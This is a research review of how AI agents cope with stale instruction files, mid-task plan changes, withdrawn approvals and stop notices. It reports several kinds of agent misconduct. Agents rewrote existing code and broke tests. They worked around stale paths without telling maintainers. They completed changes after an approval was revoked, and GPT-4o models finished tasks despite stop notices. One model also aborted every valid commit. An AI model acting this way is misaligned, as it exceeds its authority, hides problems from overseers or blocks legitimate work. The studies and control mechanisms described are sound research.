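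Recording the reason for each instruction seems to help keep instruction files short. In a simulation where a model maintained the instructions, Chakrabarti let it attach a comment to each one explaining why it was there. The instructions ended up 1% longer than necessary, compared with 211% longer without comments.

It is harder to measure how many lines are stale. Treude and Baltes ran a checker built for README files on the instruction files of 356 public repositories. In 23.0% of the repositories, it flagged possibly stale references to code, such as functions or scripts that no longer existed. These made up only 1.27% of the references checked, and the median affected repository had just one. One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references and found that 32 were stale. The checker also misses references added after a file's first version, and it can't detect a stale convention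 such as the line about `print`. Treude and Baltes present the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate.

Stale lines also occur in large, busy projects. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, found that Supabase, a database platform, had moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library while a file still contained an instruction for agents to avoid React 19 patterns. It took 13 days for someone to correct the instruction. In OpenAI's Codex repository, an instruction to update a document that no longer existed stayed in AGENTS.md for 24 days.

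### An experiment with conflicting conventions

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects to see what agents do when the instruction file and the code disagree. In each project, the existing code consistently uses one set of conventions and the instruction file prescribes another. The agent has to add a feature, which involves four or five choices, such as whether to use `print` or logging and how to store amounts of money. Each convention appears in the code in some projects and in the instruction file in others, so a model's own preferences can't explain the result.

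Every project was run twice with Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5.5, and twice with Codex CLI, using GPT-6 Sol. All the runs were then repeated with one extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, bringing the total to 320 runs.

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code named the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. One reply listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were wrong. Money and configuration were the only areas where Claude Code followed the file less than half of the time.

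Codex CLI pointed out the conflict in 2 of 80 replies. In 20 runs, it rewrote existing code to match AGENTS.md, removing a median of 198 lines. The projects' original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs when Xu and Wu restored them. In one project, Codex had replaced an enumeration called `Column` with string constants, as AGENTS.md required, so the tests could no longer import `Column`.

The extra sentence tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency in its final reply. With this sentence added, 91.4% of the choices matched the code.

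| Result | Claude Code, without sentence | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI, without sentence | Codex CLI, with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

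### Why the agents follow the file

Xu and Wu attribute this behaviour to the instruction hierarchy. The agent receives the instruction file in a user message and the code as output from a file-reading tool, and tool output ranks below user messages. This ranking protects agents from prompt injections, but it also gives an outdated line in the instruction file priority over the code it once described. If Xu and Wu are right, the extra sentence works because it is also an instruction.

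The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not rule out others, because an explicit order to follow the code would probably change the agents' behaviour whatever their reason for ignoring the code. Xu and Wu also did not include any runs without an instruction file, so it is unclear how closely the agents would have followed the code on its own.

An earlier study suggests that existing code alone may not lead agents to depart from written instructions. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave agents a written coding standard and existing code that contradicted it on four or ten points. In 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every contested decision, even when it required the worse practice, such as calculating money with floating-point numbers, which can cause rounding errors.

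The same researchers then compared three conditions in which the existing code showed the better practice. Agents used that practice in 100% of decisions when the written standard agreed with the code, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard required the worse practice. The file may influence agents more than the code does partly because it states in words what they would otherwise have to infer from examples.

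The standard in this study was an ordinary document called STYLE.md. If the agents opened it with a tool, just as they opened the code, the ranking of sources can't fully explain why they preferred it. But the tasks apparently told them to reread it, which would have given it the user's authority. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the written form or the order of reading made the difference. A clearer test would put the same rule in an instruction file in some runs and, in others, in a document that nobody mentions.

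### When the file is right and the code is old

The precedence sentence is based on the assumption that the file is outdated, which was true by design in all 40 projects. During a migration, the code is outdated instead. Suppose a team decides to replace `print` with logging and adds the new rule to CLAUDE.md while nearly all of its code still uses `print`. An agent would then find the same kind of disagreement as in the experiment. The experiment's feature requests didn't mention conventions, so the agents had little evidence to distinguish a stale file from a new rule.

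In a migration that looks like one of these projects, following the file would be right, and the precedence sentence would turn most of the agents' correct choices into errors. Xu and Wu did not test this, but Mohammadi and colleagues tested a similar case without the precedence sentence. In some of their trials, the standard stated current good practice and the code did the opposite, much like a project at the start of a migration. The agents followed the standard every time.

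In a real migration, an agent usually has more clues. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a migration from Visual Basic 6 to C#. The old source files were in a read-only folder that the instructions called a reference, and the new project had its own CLAUDE.md with separate conventions. Early in such a project, most of the code is old, so an agent that took the precedence sentence literally would copy patterns the team wants to abandon. Telling the agent that the old code is a reference might be enough to prevent that.

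A team can also write an exception into the project file, for example that new code uses logging and older modules are awaiting conversion. This should work in Codex, where the project file overrides the personal one, but Claude Code may follow either. Xu and Wu recommend that makers of agents put the precedence rule in the system prompt so that every user gets it, but the rule would then outrank a project's exception.

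The sentence is even riskier for instructions that were never descriptions of the code. If CLAUDE.md forbids building database queries from unchecked user input and old modules do it anyway, an agent would be wrong to treat the ban as outdated. The purchasing agent would make the same mistake if it concluded from last year's 4,000-euro orders that the 2,000-euro limit no longer applied. Xu and Wu distinguish rules from descriptions, and give "Run the tests before you commit" as an example of a rule that agents should follow, but their sentence leaves the agent to tell the two apart.

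Claude Code's default behaviour therefore looks more reasonable than it does from the 90.1% alone. It obeyed an instruction that nobody had withdrawn and told the user about the conflict, although a reviewer might have to change the new code. A more cautious version of the sentence would keep only the request to report inconsistencies and let the user decide whether the instruction or the code is out of date. Xu and Wu didn't test the sentence's two halves separately. Codex would benefit most from such a request, but might also need an instruction not to rewrite existing code.

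### Stale commands and paths

Code written under a stale convention often still runs. A stale path leads to a folder that isn't there, so the agent has a chance to notice. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied three real stale lines from open-source projects:

- In pyflow, which analyses Python code, the line was a command to run tests in a folder they had left in July 2026.
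- In aghub, a Rust project, it was a step in a procedure for adding a component, and the folder it named had moved.
- In cog, which packages machine-learning models, it was the old location of a source file.

Maintainers had edited the three instruction files 2, 4 and 13 times, respectively, since the code moved, without correcting the line.

The researchers gave Claude Code 22 bugs to fix, with the line left stale, corrected or removed. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and repeated each combination five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

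| Line in the instruction file | Left stale | Removed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Procedure (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Whether the agents used a stale line depended largely on the task. Every fix in pyflow ended with running the tests, so agents nearly always needed the test command. None of the cog tasks needed the file named in the stale line, so the cog result doesn't show that outdated locations are harmless. In aghub, agents used the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report described only the general area, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function.

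Claude Code marked none of the failed pyflow calls as errors. The old folder was gone, so the test program found no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had passed its output through `tail` or `head`, which show only the last or first lines, and the shell reported the second program's success instead of the test program's error. In all 40 of Sonnet's runs, the output still included a message that no tests had run. In 19 of those runs, the first check of the finished fix ran no tests.

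The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had, so a benchmark that scores only the final code would have missed the problem. Sonnet typically made 7.8 tool calls with the stale test command and 5.8 with the corrected one. This was the only measurable difference, and it isn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to tell whether the stale command added calls. Two extra calls matter little for one bug, but they may recur in every session that reaches the line.

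### Correcting a line or deleting it

Deleting a stale line takes less thought than correcting it, but works less well. Without the test command, Sonnet again needed 7.8 calls, because it had to work out how to run the tests. In aghub, agents sometimes guessed the old folder from the code's structure, even though no file mentioned it any more. Mohammadi and colleagues also got the best results with a correct standard, worse results with none and the worst with a stale one.

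They conclude that deleting an out-of-date convention file is better than leaving it in place. That follows for their experiment, where the stale standard was wrong on every point they scored. But the median file in Chakrabarti's data has 39 instructions, and deleting all of them to remove one bad one could easily do more harm than good. Weak evidence also suggests that having such files helps. Among open-source projects whose first AI coding tool was an agent, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that code complexity rose after adoption by 53% in projects without AI configuration files and by 27% in projects with them. That difference may instead arise because more disciplined teams are more likely to write these files.

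### Agents that work around a stale line without reporting it

In the runs that used an old path, the agents nearly always recovered, usually within a few calls. Mehtiyev and colleagues found that the agents' final replies mentioned the stale path in only 21 of these 133 runs and never proposed correcting the line. The agents did not edit an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Leaving the file alone is defensible, since their task was to fix a bug and few teams would want an agent to change its own standing instructions unasked. But a maintainer who isn't told about the stale path has no reason to look at the file.

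In Xu and Wu's study, by contrast, Claude Code reported a conflict in 79 of 80 runs. Both studies used Sonnet 5.5, but in the later one it mentioned the stale path in only 17 of 71 runs that used the path. A likely reason is that a conflict over conventions affects the code the agent delivers, whereas a wrong path adds extra steps but doesn't change the result. The pyflow runs support this. In one group of 20 runs, Sonnet usually came across the missing folder while checking its fix, and it mentioned the problem in 17 of them. In the other 20, it came across the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it.

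The studies' other differences also come largely from their design. Xu and Wu, like Mohammadi and colleagues, made the agent choose between a written rule and the code several times in every run. The 90.1% is the share of those conflicts in which the agent followed the file, so it is weak evidence of how many everyday tasks go wrong. The bugs in pyflow, aghub and cog, by contrast, only sometimes led an agent to the stale line. Codex rewrote existing code in a quarter of its runs without the precedence sentence, but no agent in the trials by Mohammadi and colleagues altered the contradictory code. These results are harder to reconcile, and whether an agent rewrites code may depend on the model or the task.

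An agent can't learn where a folder has gone from the precedence sentence, but the instruction in it to report inconsistencies might have brought the pyflow command to the maintainers' attention. Nobody has tested the sentence on stale paths. Anthropic advises users to review their instruction files periodically, and they can also ask Claude Code to search the files for outdated lines. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that maintainers with limited time start with the commands that most tasks use, such as the one that runs the tests.

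## Plans and policies that change during a task

A coding agent that finds a folder missing can usually locate the new one within a few calls. Recovery takes more work when an agent's instructions change after it has booked flights, sent emails or paid deposits. The agent must work out which completed steps depended on the old plan, undo those it can, and make up for the rest. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on website tasks in which the user added, changed or withdrew a requirement partway through. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions or failed to update what they had already done on the site to match the new request.

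### Finding the steps that depended on the old plan

When a new request replaces an old one, the old run has to stop first, because it can otherwise keep producing output. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that first withdraws the old run's permission to publish, then passes its valid completed work to the new run. The system published no obsolete output when the researchers replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents.

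Software needs a record of what each completed step depended on to find the steps that a change affects. *DeepRewind* (2026) tracks how a research agent's claims, plans and draft passages depend on its early decisions. It traces the idea of keeping such records to programs from the 1970s that stored the justification for each belief. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a version for agents with long-term memory, in which software links each memory entry to the claims, plans and actions that used it. The software follows the links forward from a faulty entry and repeats the affected steps that matter for the answer, but keeps any step that has independent, trusted support. For example, if the purchasing agent picked a warehouse based on an outdated note, but the director's latest message names the same warehouse, the software keeps that choice.

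This repairs only the agent's own records. For effects on the outside world, agents can use sagas, a database method that pairs each step with a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. *SagaLLM* (2025) stores each step's inputs and outputs for this purpose, and uses a dependency graph to run several compensating actions in order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the right compensating action and its inputs, which the model may invent. A compensating action can also fail, and it may not reverse every consequence, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

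### How far back to go

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by how well the agent can undo them.

| Class | Definition | Example | If it conflicts with the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Changes nothing in the outside world | Searching for flights | Nothing to undo |
| Reversible | Has an exact inverse | Creating a file | The agent undoes it cheaply |
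| Compensable | Has no exact inverse, but an acceptable remedy exists | Booking a ticket with a cancellation fee | The remedy always costs something |
| Irreversible | Has no remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one | Making a payment that has settled | The agent can't fully meet the new plan |

(Zhai and colleagues call read-only actions "idempotent", a word that usually describes actions that have no further effect when repeated.)

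They conclude that irreversible steps limit an agent's flexibility, since even a better model can't unsend an email. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but in practice it means an agent should leave steps that are hard to undo until as late as possible.

Their method, the Revision Absorber, goes through the completed steps in order when a change arrives. A language model judges whether each compensable or irreversible step still fits the new plan. If step *i* is the earliest that doesn't, the agent returns to step

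*k* = *i* − 1

It keeps everything up to step *k*, undoes or compensates for every later step where it can, and replans the rest. The total cost is that of compensation plus the abandoned work. Returning to step *k* has the lowest cost, because returning to a later point would leave the conflicting step in place and going back further would throw away valid work. The proof assumes that going back further never costs less, and that only compensable and irreversible steps can conflict with the new plan.

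### A trip that moves by a day

Suppose an agent is arranging an operations manager's trip to a trade fair in Milan. After the agent has completed six steps, the manager asks to fly on 13 May instead of 12 May.

| Step | Class | Still fits? | What the Absorber does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for flights and hotels | Read-only | Yes | Keeps it |
| 2. Draft an itinerary starting on 12 May | Reversible | No | Keeps it without checking |
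| 3. Buy a fair ticket for 14 May (15 euros to cancel) | Compensable | Yes | Keeps it |
| 4. Book a flight on 12 May (60 euros to cancel) | Compensable | No | Cancels it |
| 5. Reserve a van for 14 May (20 euros to cancel) | Compensable | Yes | Cancels it |
| 6. Pay a non-refundable 90-euro deposit for a room on 12 May | Irreversible | No | Can't undo it |

The earliest conflict is at step 4, so the agent returns to step 3. It pays 60 euros to cancel the flight and 20 to cancel the van, then has to reserve the same van again. A system that tracked dependencies would have kept the van reservation. The proof doesn't cover this option, because it compares only the steps the agent could return to and assumes the agent undoes everything after the chosen step. The old itinerary also remains unless the model detects the wrong date when it plans again.

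The change costs at least 150 euros, including the lost deposit, and the manager might rather keep the original flight. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that when a step is irreversible, the system should let the user decide what to do instead of attempting a rollback. The agent should therefore ask before it cancels anything, but the Absorber handles the steps in order and would cancel the flight before reaching the deposit.

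### Results on StreamBench

Zhai and colleagues tested the Absorber on StreamBench, which has three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. They varied the available tools so that 25% to 100% were read-only or reversible. Each change came immediately after the first compensable step and contradicted it. DeepSeek-V3 carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of the model scored the results from 1 to 5.

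The table compares the Absorber with an agent that knew about the change from the start and with three simpler responses. "Add" means the agent reads the change and carries on without undoing anything.

| Read-only or reversible tools | Knew from the start | Absorber | Start over | Add | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.89 | 3.70 | 3.93 | 3.70 | 1.96 |
| 75% | 3.83 | 3.06 | 3.07 | 2.78 | 2.47 |
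| 50% | 3.52 | 2.84 | 2.80 | 2.96 | 2.15 |
| 25% | 3.36 | 2.92 | 2.67 | 2.92 | 1.93 |

Quality was generally lower when fewer tools were reversible, even for the agent that knew about the change from the start. The Absorber scored about as well as starting over and discarded far fewer completed steps (0.78 per run versus 11.41). But that result depends largely on when the changes occur, because an agent that has just taken its first compensable step has only one step to discard. The Absorber also used more tokens than starting over, about 137,000 per run versus 117,000.

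The case for rolling back at all is weaker. Adding the change without rolling back matched or beat the Absorber at three of the four levels. Zhai and colleagues report overall averages of 3.07 for the Absorber and 2.78 for adding the change, but the figures in their table average 3.13 and 3.09, which are nearly the same. Rolling back helped most when the user imposed a new restriction, such as a budget cap (2.72 versus 1.92), and not at all when the user only added a request (3.60 versus 3.63). With Claude Haiku 4.5, the Absorber scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the change (2.08) and below starting over (2.48).

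### Learning what a policy means

An agent may also have to change how it reads a policy whose text stays the same. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon et al., 2026) studies cases where a written policy differs from what the company wants. One airline policy offers compensation if a customer complains about a delayed flight "and wants to change or cancel", but the airline also means to compensate eligible customers who keep their booking. An agent that follows the text refuses to compensate these customers.

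PolicyBank builds a memory from tests run before the agent goes into service. A developer marks each attempt as a success or failure and explains what the agent should have done. A second model reviews the attempt and adds a memory entry, revises one or leaves the memory unchanged. Each entry covers one use of one tool, such as cancelling an insured booking, and states when the entry applies, what to check, who is eligible and what to do. It also records how the intended rule differs from the written policy. The agent looks up relevant entries during later conversations.

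Choi and colleagues tested this on tau-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Audits had found that some of its answer keys contradict its written policies. The researchers left these contradictions in place and treated the answer keys as the company's real intentions. They identified four gaps affecting ten tasks, and wrote three variants of each task: a simpler one, one with a different customer or booking, and a more complicated one. The variants came directly after the original task, so the agent could apply the feedback immediately. The table shows success rates on the variants, including those of ReasoningBank, a memory system that stores general lessons from successes and failures.

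| Setting and model | No memory | ReasoningBank | PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 23% | 74% |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 45% | 72% |
| Shop, Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 64% | 83% |
| Shop, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 45% | 78% |

The improvement is large, but the agent was less consistent than these figures suggest. In the airline setting, Gemini succeeded in all four attempts on only 48% of the variants. Gemini also depended heavily on the developer's explanations. Its success rate was 31% when the feedback said only whether an attempt had succeeded, compared with 90% when it received the researchers' own clarification of the policy. The results show that an agent can apply a person's correction to similar cases, but are much weaker evidence that it can discover what a policy means on its own.

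### What stops an agent from learning a wrong reading

In PolicyBank, the main protection against a misread policy is further feedback. After feedback on one insured booking, the agent read the insurance policy so broadly that it later allowed an ineligible cancellation. More feedback taught it to distinguish unforeseen reasons for cancelling from voluntary ones. Without that second case in the tests, the agent would have gone into service with the wrong reading. Choi and colleagues assume that feedback is trustworthy and leave mistaken or malicious feedback to future work.

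The correct reading of the policy is unclear. The written policy covers cancellations for "health or weather reasons". The researchers' clarification extends this to unforeseen circumstances in one place and to any reason the customer states in another. One of their variants expects the agent to accept "change of plans" as a reason, which sounds voluntary. The airline might also have meant what it wrote, in which case PolicyBank taught the agent to repeat an error in the answer key.

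The entries are at least short and specific enough for a person to review. A company could require the policy's owner to approve any entry that allows more than the policy's text does, and test it on requests that the agent should still refuse. The owner would also have to review the entries whenever the policy changed, or the agent could apply an old interpretation to new text.

### Acting on outdated claims without checking them

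An agent can also abandon a valid plan because it believes an outdated claim. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) introduces EnvTrustBench, which tests this with 55 cases from 11 scenarios. In each case, the agent comes across a plausible but false claim that it could check against current evidence. Fourteen combinations of model and agent software acted on the false claim in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83%. The lowest rate was 55%, for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

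Some of the claims are wrong or malicious rather than outdated. The table describes three scenarios that involve outdated information, with 350 runs each.

| Decision | Outdated claim | What the agent could have checked | Runs that followed the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to export a report | An old note recommends the previous address | The job request and the current list of addresses | 80% |
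| Which login software to use | Guidance claims that the service still needs an old helper program | The service's specification, settings and compatibility table | 86% |
| Which billing ledger to use | Guidance claims that billing still relies on an archived ledger | The current request, the list of ledgers and the policy | 93% |

These figures don't measure how often the agents checked, since an agent could read the right evidence and still choose wrongly. Sheng and colleagues looked closely at one case that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 got right every time, in which a downloaded script contained a claim that a database migration should go ahead. The agent read the script without running it, saw that it would overwrite the decision file, and consulted the approval records. But Claude Code with the same model followed the false claim in every run of the login and billing scenarios, so one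 careful run is weak evidence of how an agent will behave elsewhere.

The researchers used results from earlier runs to design later cases, so the 83% is not an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary use. They also inspected the code of four open-source agent programs. All four could restrict risky commands, but none enforced a check that the information behind a command was current.

### Cleaning up leftover work

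*ClawForge* (2026), by Lai, Xia and colleagues, tests seven models on 362 tasks in which the task boards, calendars and files already contain stale or half-finished work. In one type of task, the agent has to replace an item that someone set up wrongly, such as an outdated follow-up task for a product release in Seattle. The agent could find the item by inspecting the task board, and the request included an instruction to check whether the next step was stale. The models still fully succeeded in only 0 to 17% of these tasks. They typically closed the old item without creating the new one, or created the new one and left the old one open.

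The agents did better at resuming interrupted work. In one such task, the agent could see from the task board and calendar that the next step and the meeting for a New York release were already in place, and that only a file and a recap email were missing. Success ranged from 17% for Kimi K2.5 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to whether a model inspected the existing work before acting, since models that skipped this step tended to create duplicates. However, they don't report how often each model did this check.

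Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 2% of the replacement tasks, so inspection alone doesn't solve the problem. The results come from single runs, so small differences between models mean little. The scoring is strict, and models often completed part of a repair before failing, but a partial replacement can be worse than none. If the purchasing agent orders from a new supplier and doesn't cancel the original order, the furniture maker pays for two deliveries.

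## Approvals withdrawn before the agent acts

An agent can't always reverse an order, so the approval has to be in force when it orders. The purchasing agent might read the approval for the sanding machine on Monday but not order until Thursday, when the supplier confirms a delivery date. If the manager withdraws the approval on Wednesday and the agent doesn't check again, it will order the machine without a valid approval.

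Security researchers call this gap "time of check to time of use". A program checks a condition, assumes it still holds, and acts after something has changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) takes the idea from a 1996 paper by Bishop and Dilger on how programs access files. Agents face this problem because they usually check and act in separate tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong found that in 56 of 66 banking, travel and office tasks, a later call relied on data that could have changed since an earlier call read it.

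In Lilienthal and Hong's office-chat tasks, GPT-4o took an average of 1.70 seconds between the two calls. Merging both into one tool cut this to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. A small gap remains, and merging the calls can't help an agent that has to wait days for a supplier. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, found only two papers on this problem, including Lilienthal and Hong's.

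### Why an unchanged version proves little

Many services use version numbers to prevent outdated changes. For example, an agent can ask a service to update a record only if it is still at version 7, and the service rejects the update if someone has edited the record since. But approvals are often kept in a different system. Suppose a manager approves the purchase of a sanding machine, then withdraws the approval. The supplier's quotation still shows the same machine, price and version number, so the version check passes.

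In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested several checks on a ticket system that got its approvals from a separate service. The approval ended while the ticket stayed the same. The table shows what happened to the change the agent had requested. All 15 runs of each combination gave the same result.

| When the approval ended | No check | Version number only | Software rereads both services first | Single-use reservation |
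|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the last check | Applied | Applied | Refused | Refused |
| Just after the last check | Applied | Applied | Applied | Refused |

Rereading the approval shortly before acting therefore helps, but someone can still withdraw it in the brief gap between the rereading and the action. The reservation in the last column is part of a method called commit-time authorization.

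### Five kinds of evidence

Commit-time authorization checks whether an action is allowed at its commit point, the last moment the system can still withhold it. It uses five kinds of evidence, often from different people or systems.

| Evidence | What it has to show | For the sanding machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact action | The manager's approval still stands |
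| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The quotation is the version the manager saw |
| Dependencies | Required earlier steps are complete | The safety officer has finished reviewing the machine |
| Binding | The request matches what the approval covers | The order names the same supplier, machine and price |
| Eligibility | The agent may still act by this route | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

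Every policy must require a grant and a binding, while the other three can be optional. In symbols, *c* is the exact action, including its target and content. *J* is one justification, made up of a grant *g*, premises *P*, dependencies *O*, a binding *b* and eligibility *e*. The justification is valid if

Valid(*J*) = Shape(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*)

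The symbol ∧ means "and". Shape requires each necessary piece of evidence to appear exactly once. Trusted requires each piece to come from a service entitled to issue it, and Coherent requires all of them to belong to the same justification. The remaining five conditions test the rows of the table against current records. If *C* is the set of available justifications, the action may go ahead when

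∃ *J* ∈ *C*: Valid(*J*)

which means that at least one justification passes every test. So if the finance director has separately approved the sanding machine, the manager's withdrawal doesn't stop the purchase. A company that wants either of them to be able to stop it would have to write that into the policy, for example by making the absence of an objection a premise.

### Two invalid approvals that seem to make a valid one

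The Coherent condition prevents an error that can occur even when every piece of evidence is genuine and current. In Santos-Grueiro's example, someone gives approval 3 for a change to a ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 remains live.

| | Approval | Ticket version | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Live | 7, out of date | No |
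| Approval 4 | Revoked | 8, current | No |
| Mixture of both | Live (from approval 3) | 8, current (from approval 4) | Only in appearance |

Software that checks separately for a live approval and a current version would find both and make the change, even though nobody who still approves of the change has approved it for version 8. Commit-time authorization rejects this mix of evidence from different approvals because each piece must be labeled with the approval it belongs to. When Santos-Grueiro removed this condition from a working system, the system accepted the mix. The error has so far appeared only in constructed cases, so it is unclear how often it would happen in practice.

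### Checking and acting in one step

Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, sits between the agent and the service that makes the change. The agent can propose an action but can't supply its own evidence. CommitGate collects signed statements from the approval service and the other record owners, then selects one complete justification. The service that makes the change rechecks the justification and applies the change in one indivisible operation, so nobody can withdraw the approval between the check and the change.

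A service can't do this alone if another system holds the approvals. In that case, that system issues a reservation, which permits one exact action once and soon expires. This creates a small new gap, because withdrawing the approval doesn't cancel a reservation already issued. With a ten-second reservation, the purchasing agent could still place the order almost ten seconds after the manager withdraws approval.

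Shorter reservations reduce that risk, but more of them expire unused. In a test with two cloud machines and 16 simultaneous requests for different records, 96.75% of the changes finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and all of them within 300 milliseconds. Compared with a direct check of the same evidence, CommitGate added an average of less than a millisecond to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

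The furniture maker can't install such a check in a supplier's order system, but it could put one in its own software that sends the orders. Sending the order would then be the commit point.

### Whether agents notice that an approval has ended

Santos-Grueiro also tested five models without a protective check. The system prompt allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In each of 18 tasks, the agent had to read records, prepare a change and make it. After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Each task had two such events, giving 36 runs per condition.

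In one condition, the agent received no signal of the change. In another, a factual notice of the change came with the result of the preparation step. In the third, the agent had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows the number of unauthorized completions, in which the agent finished the task by doing something it was no longer allowed to do. The last column shows how often agents with the status tool used it after the change.

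| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Looked up the status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's interface refused some of its requests under a cybersecurity rule that also affects harmless work.)

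The first column makes the models look more careless than they were. In 22 of the 36 runs, the agent's ordinary tools couldn't reveal the change, so any agent that finished the task would break the rule. In the other 14, rereading a record would have revealed the change, but GPT still completed 8 of these runs without authority, Sonnet 9 and Gemma 13.

When the three strongest models were told that an approval had ended, they almost never acted on it. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures in cases with a notice, the model had sent the change together with the preparation step, before the notice could arrive.

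Only GPT reliably used the status tool without being prompted, and it didn't check first in a second experiment, in which agents fixed software bugs and published the result. The instructions named a status command, but when the owner silently revoked permission to publish to the live system, GPT, Sonnet and Fable never used the command before their first attempt. With only a version check in place, they published to the live system in all 12 of these runs, with code that passed its tests. In another 12 runs with CommitGate, no attempt to publish to the live system succeeded. In 11 of them, the agents then followed their instructions to publish to a test system, for which they had separate permission.

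An ordinary benchmark wouldn't reveal that an agent had acted on a withdrawn approval. Santos-Grueiro added revocable approvals to three tasks from tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and withdrew them just before the agent's first change. GPT, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma made the unauthorized change in all 12 of their unprotected runs. The official scorer gave full credit each time because it checks only the final state of the database.

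Using the model as the final check can also stop legitimate work. In a simpler test, each model saw whether its evidence was still valid, then chose to commit or abort. GPT committed in only 4 of 215 invalid cases but also aborted all 54 valid ones, citing a recheck that the test didn't allow. Qwen committed in 207 of the invalid cases.

### Telling a running agent to stop

The good results with notices may not apply to older models or other kinds of messages. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent a stop notice to agents that were checking a server's health. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini continued the task in all 40 runs. They never mentioned the notice when it came at the end of a tool result. When it came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it all 20 times but still finished the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs.

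Ignoring a stop notice in a tool result is partly defensible because, under OpenAI's rule, such text has no authority by default, and an attacker could have written it. Neither reason explains why the models also ignored the message in the conversation. Software that ended the run as soon as the notice appeared worked in all 120 trials with six models.

Ending an agent's run may not stop an action it has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which the controller confirms the cancellation and revokes the agent's access token, and the program exits. But the agent has already put a message in another company's queue, and a remote worker can still carry it out. In Zhu and Wang's tests, services accepted such late actions when the system had only cancelled the run or stopped issuing new permissions. The services refused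 the actions only after receiving an instruction to reject anything that relied on the old permission. Zhu and Wang's method reports a shutdown as complete only when every registered service has accounted for its outstanding work. If evidence is missing, it reports the result as "indeterminate".

People sometimes forget to withdraw a permission. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied coding agents that received access to a file for one part of a task and kept it afterwards. A system that removed the access when that part was finished refused all 10 later attempts to use it, while the same set-up without removal allowed all 10. The design makes this result expected, but it shows that approval for a subtask should expire when the subtask is finished.

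### Failures in released products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products. The vendors have since fixed all the reported flaws. In 12 of the advisories, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. For example, a Claude Code user could approve a plugin pinned to one version and get a different version from a branch with the same name.

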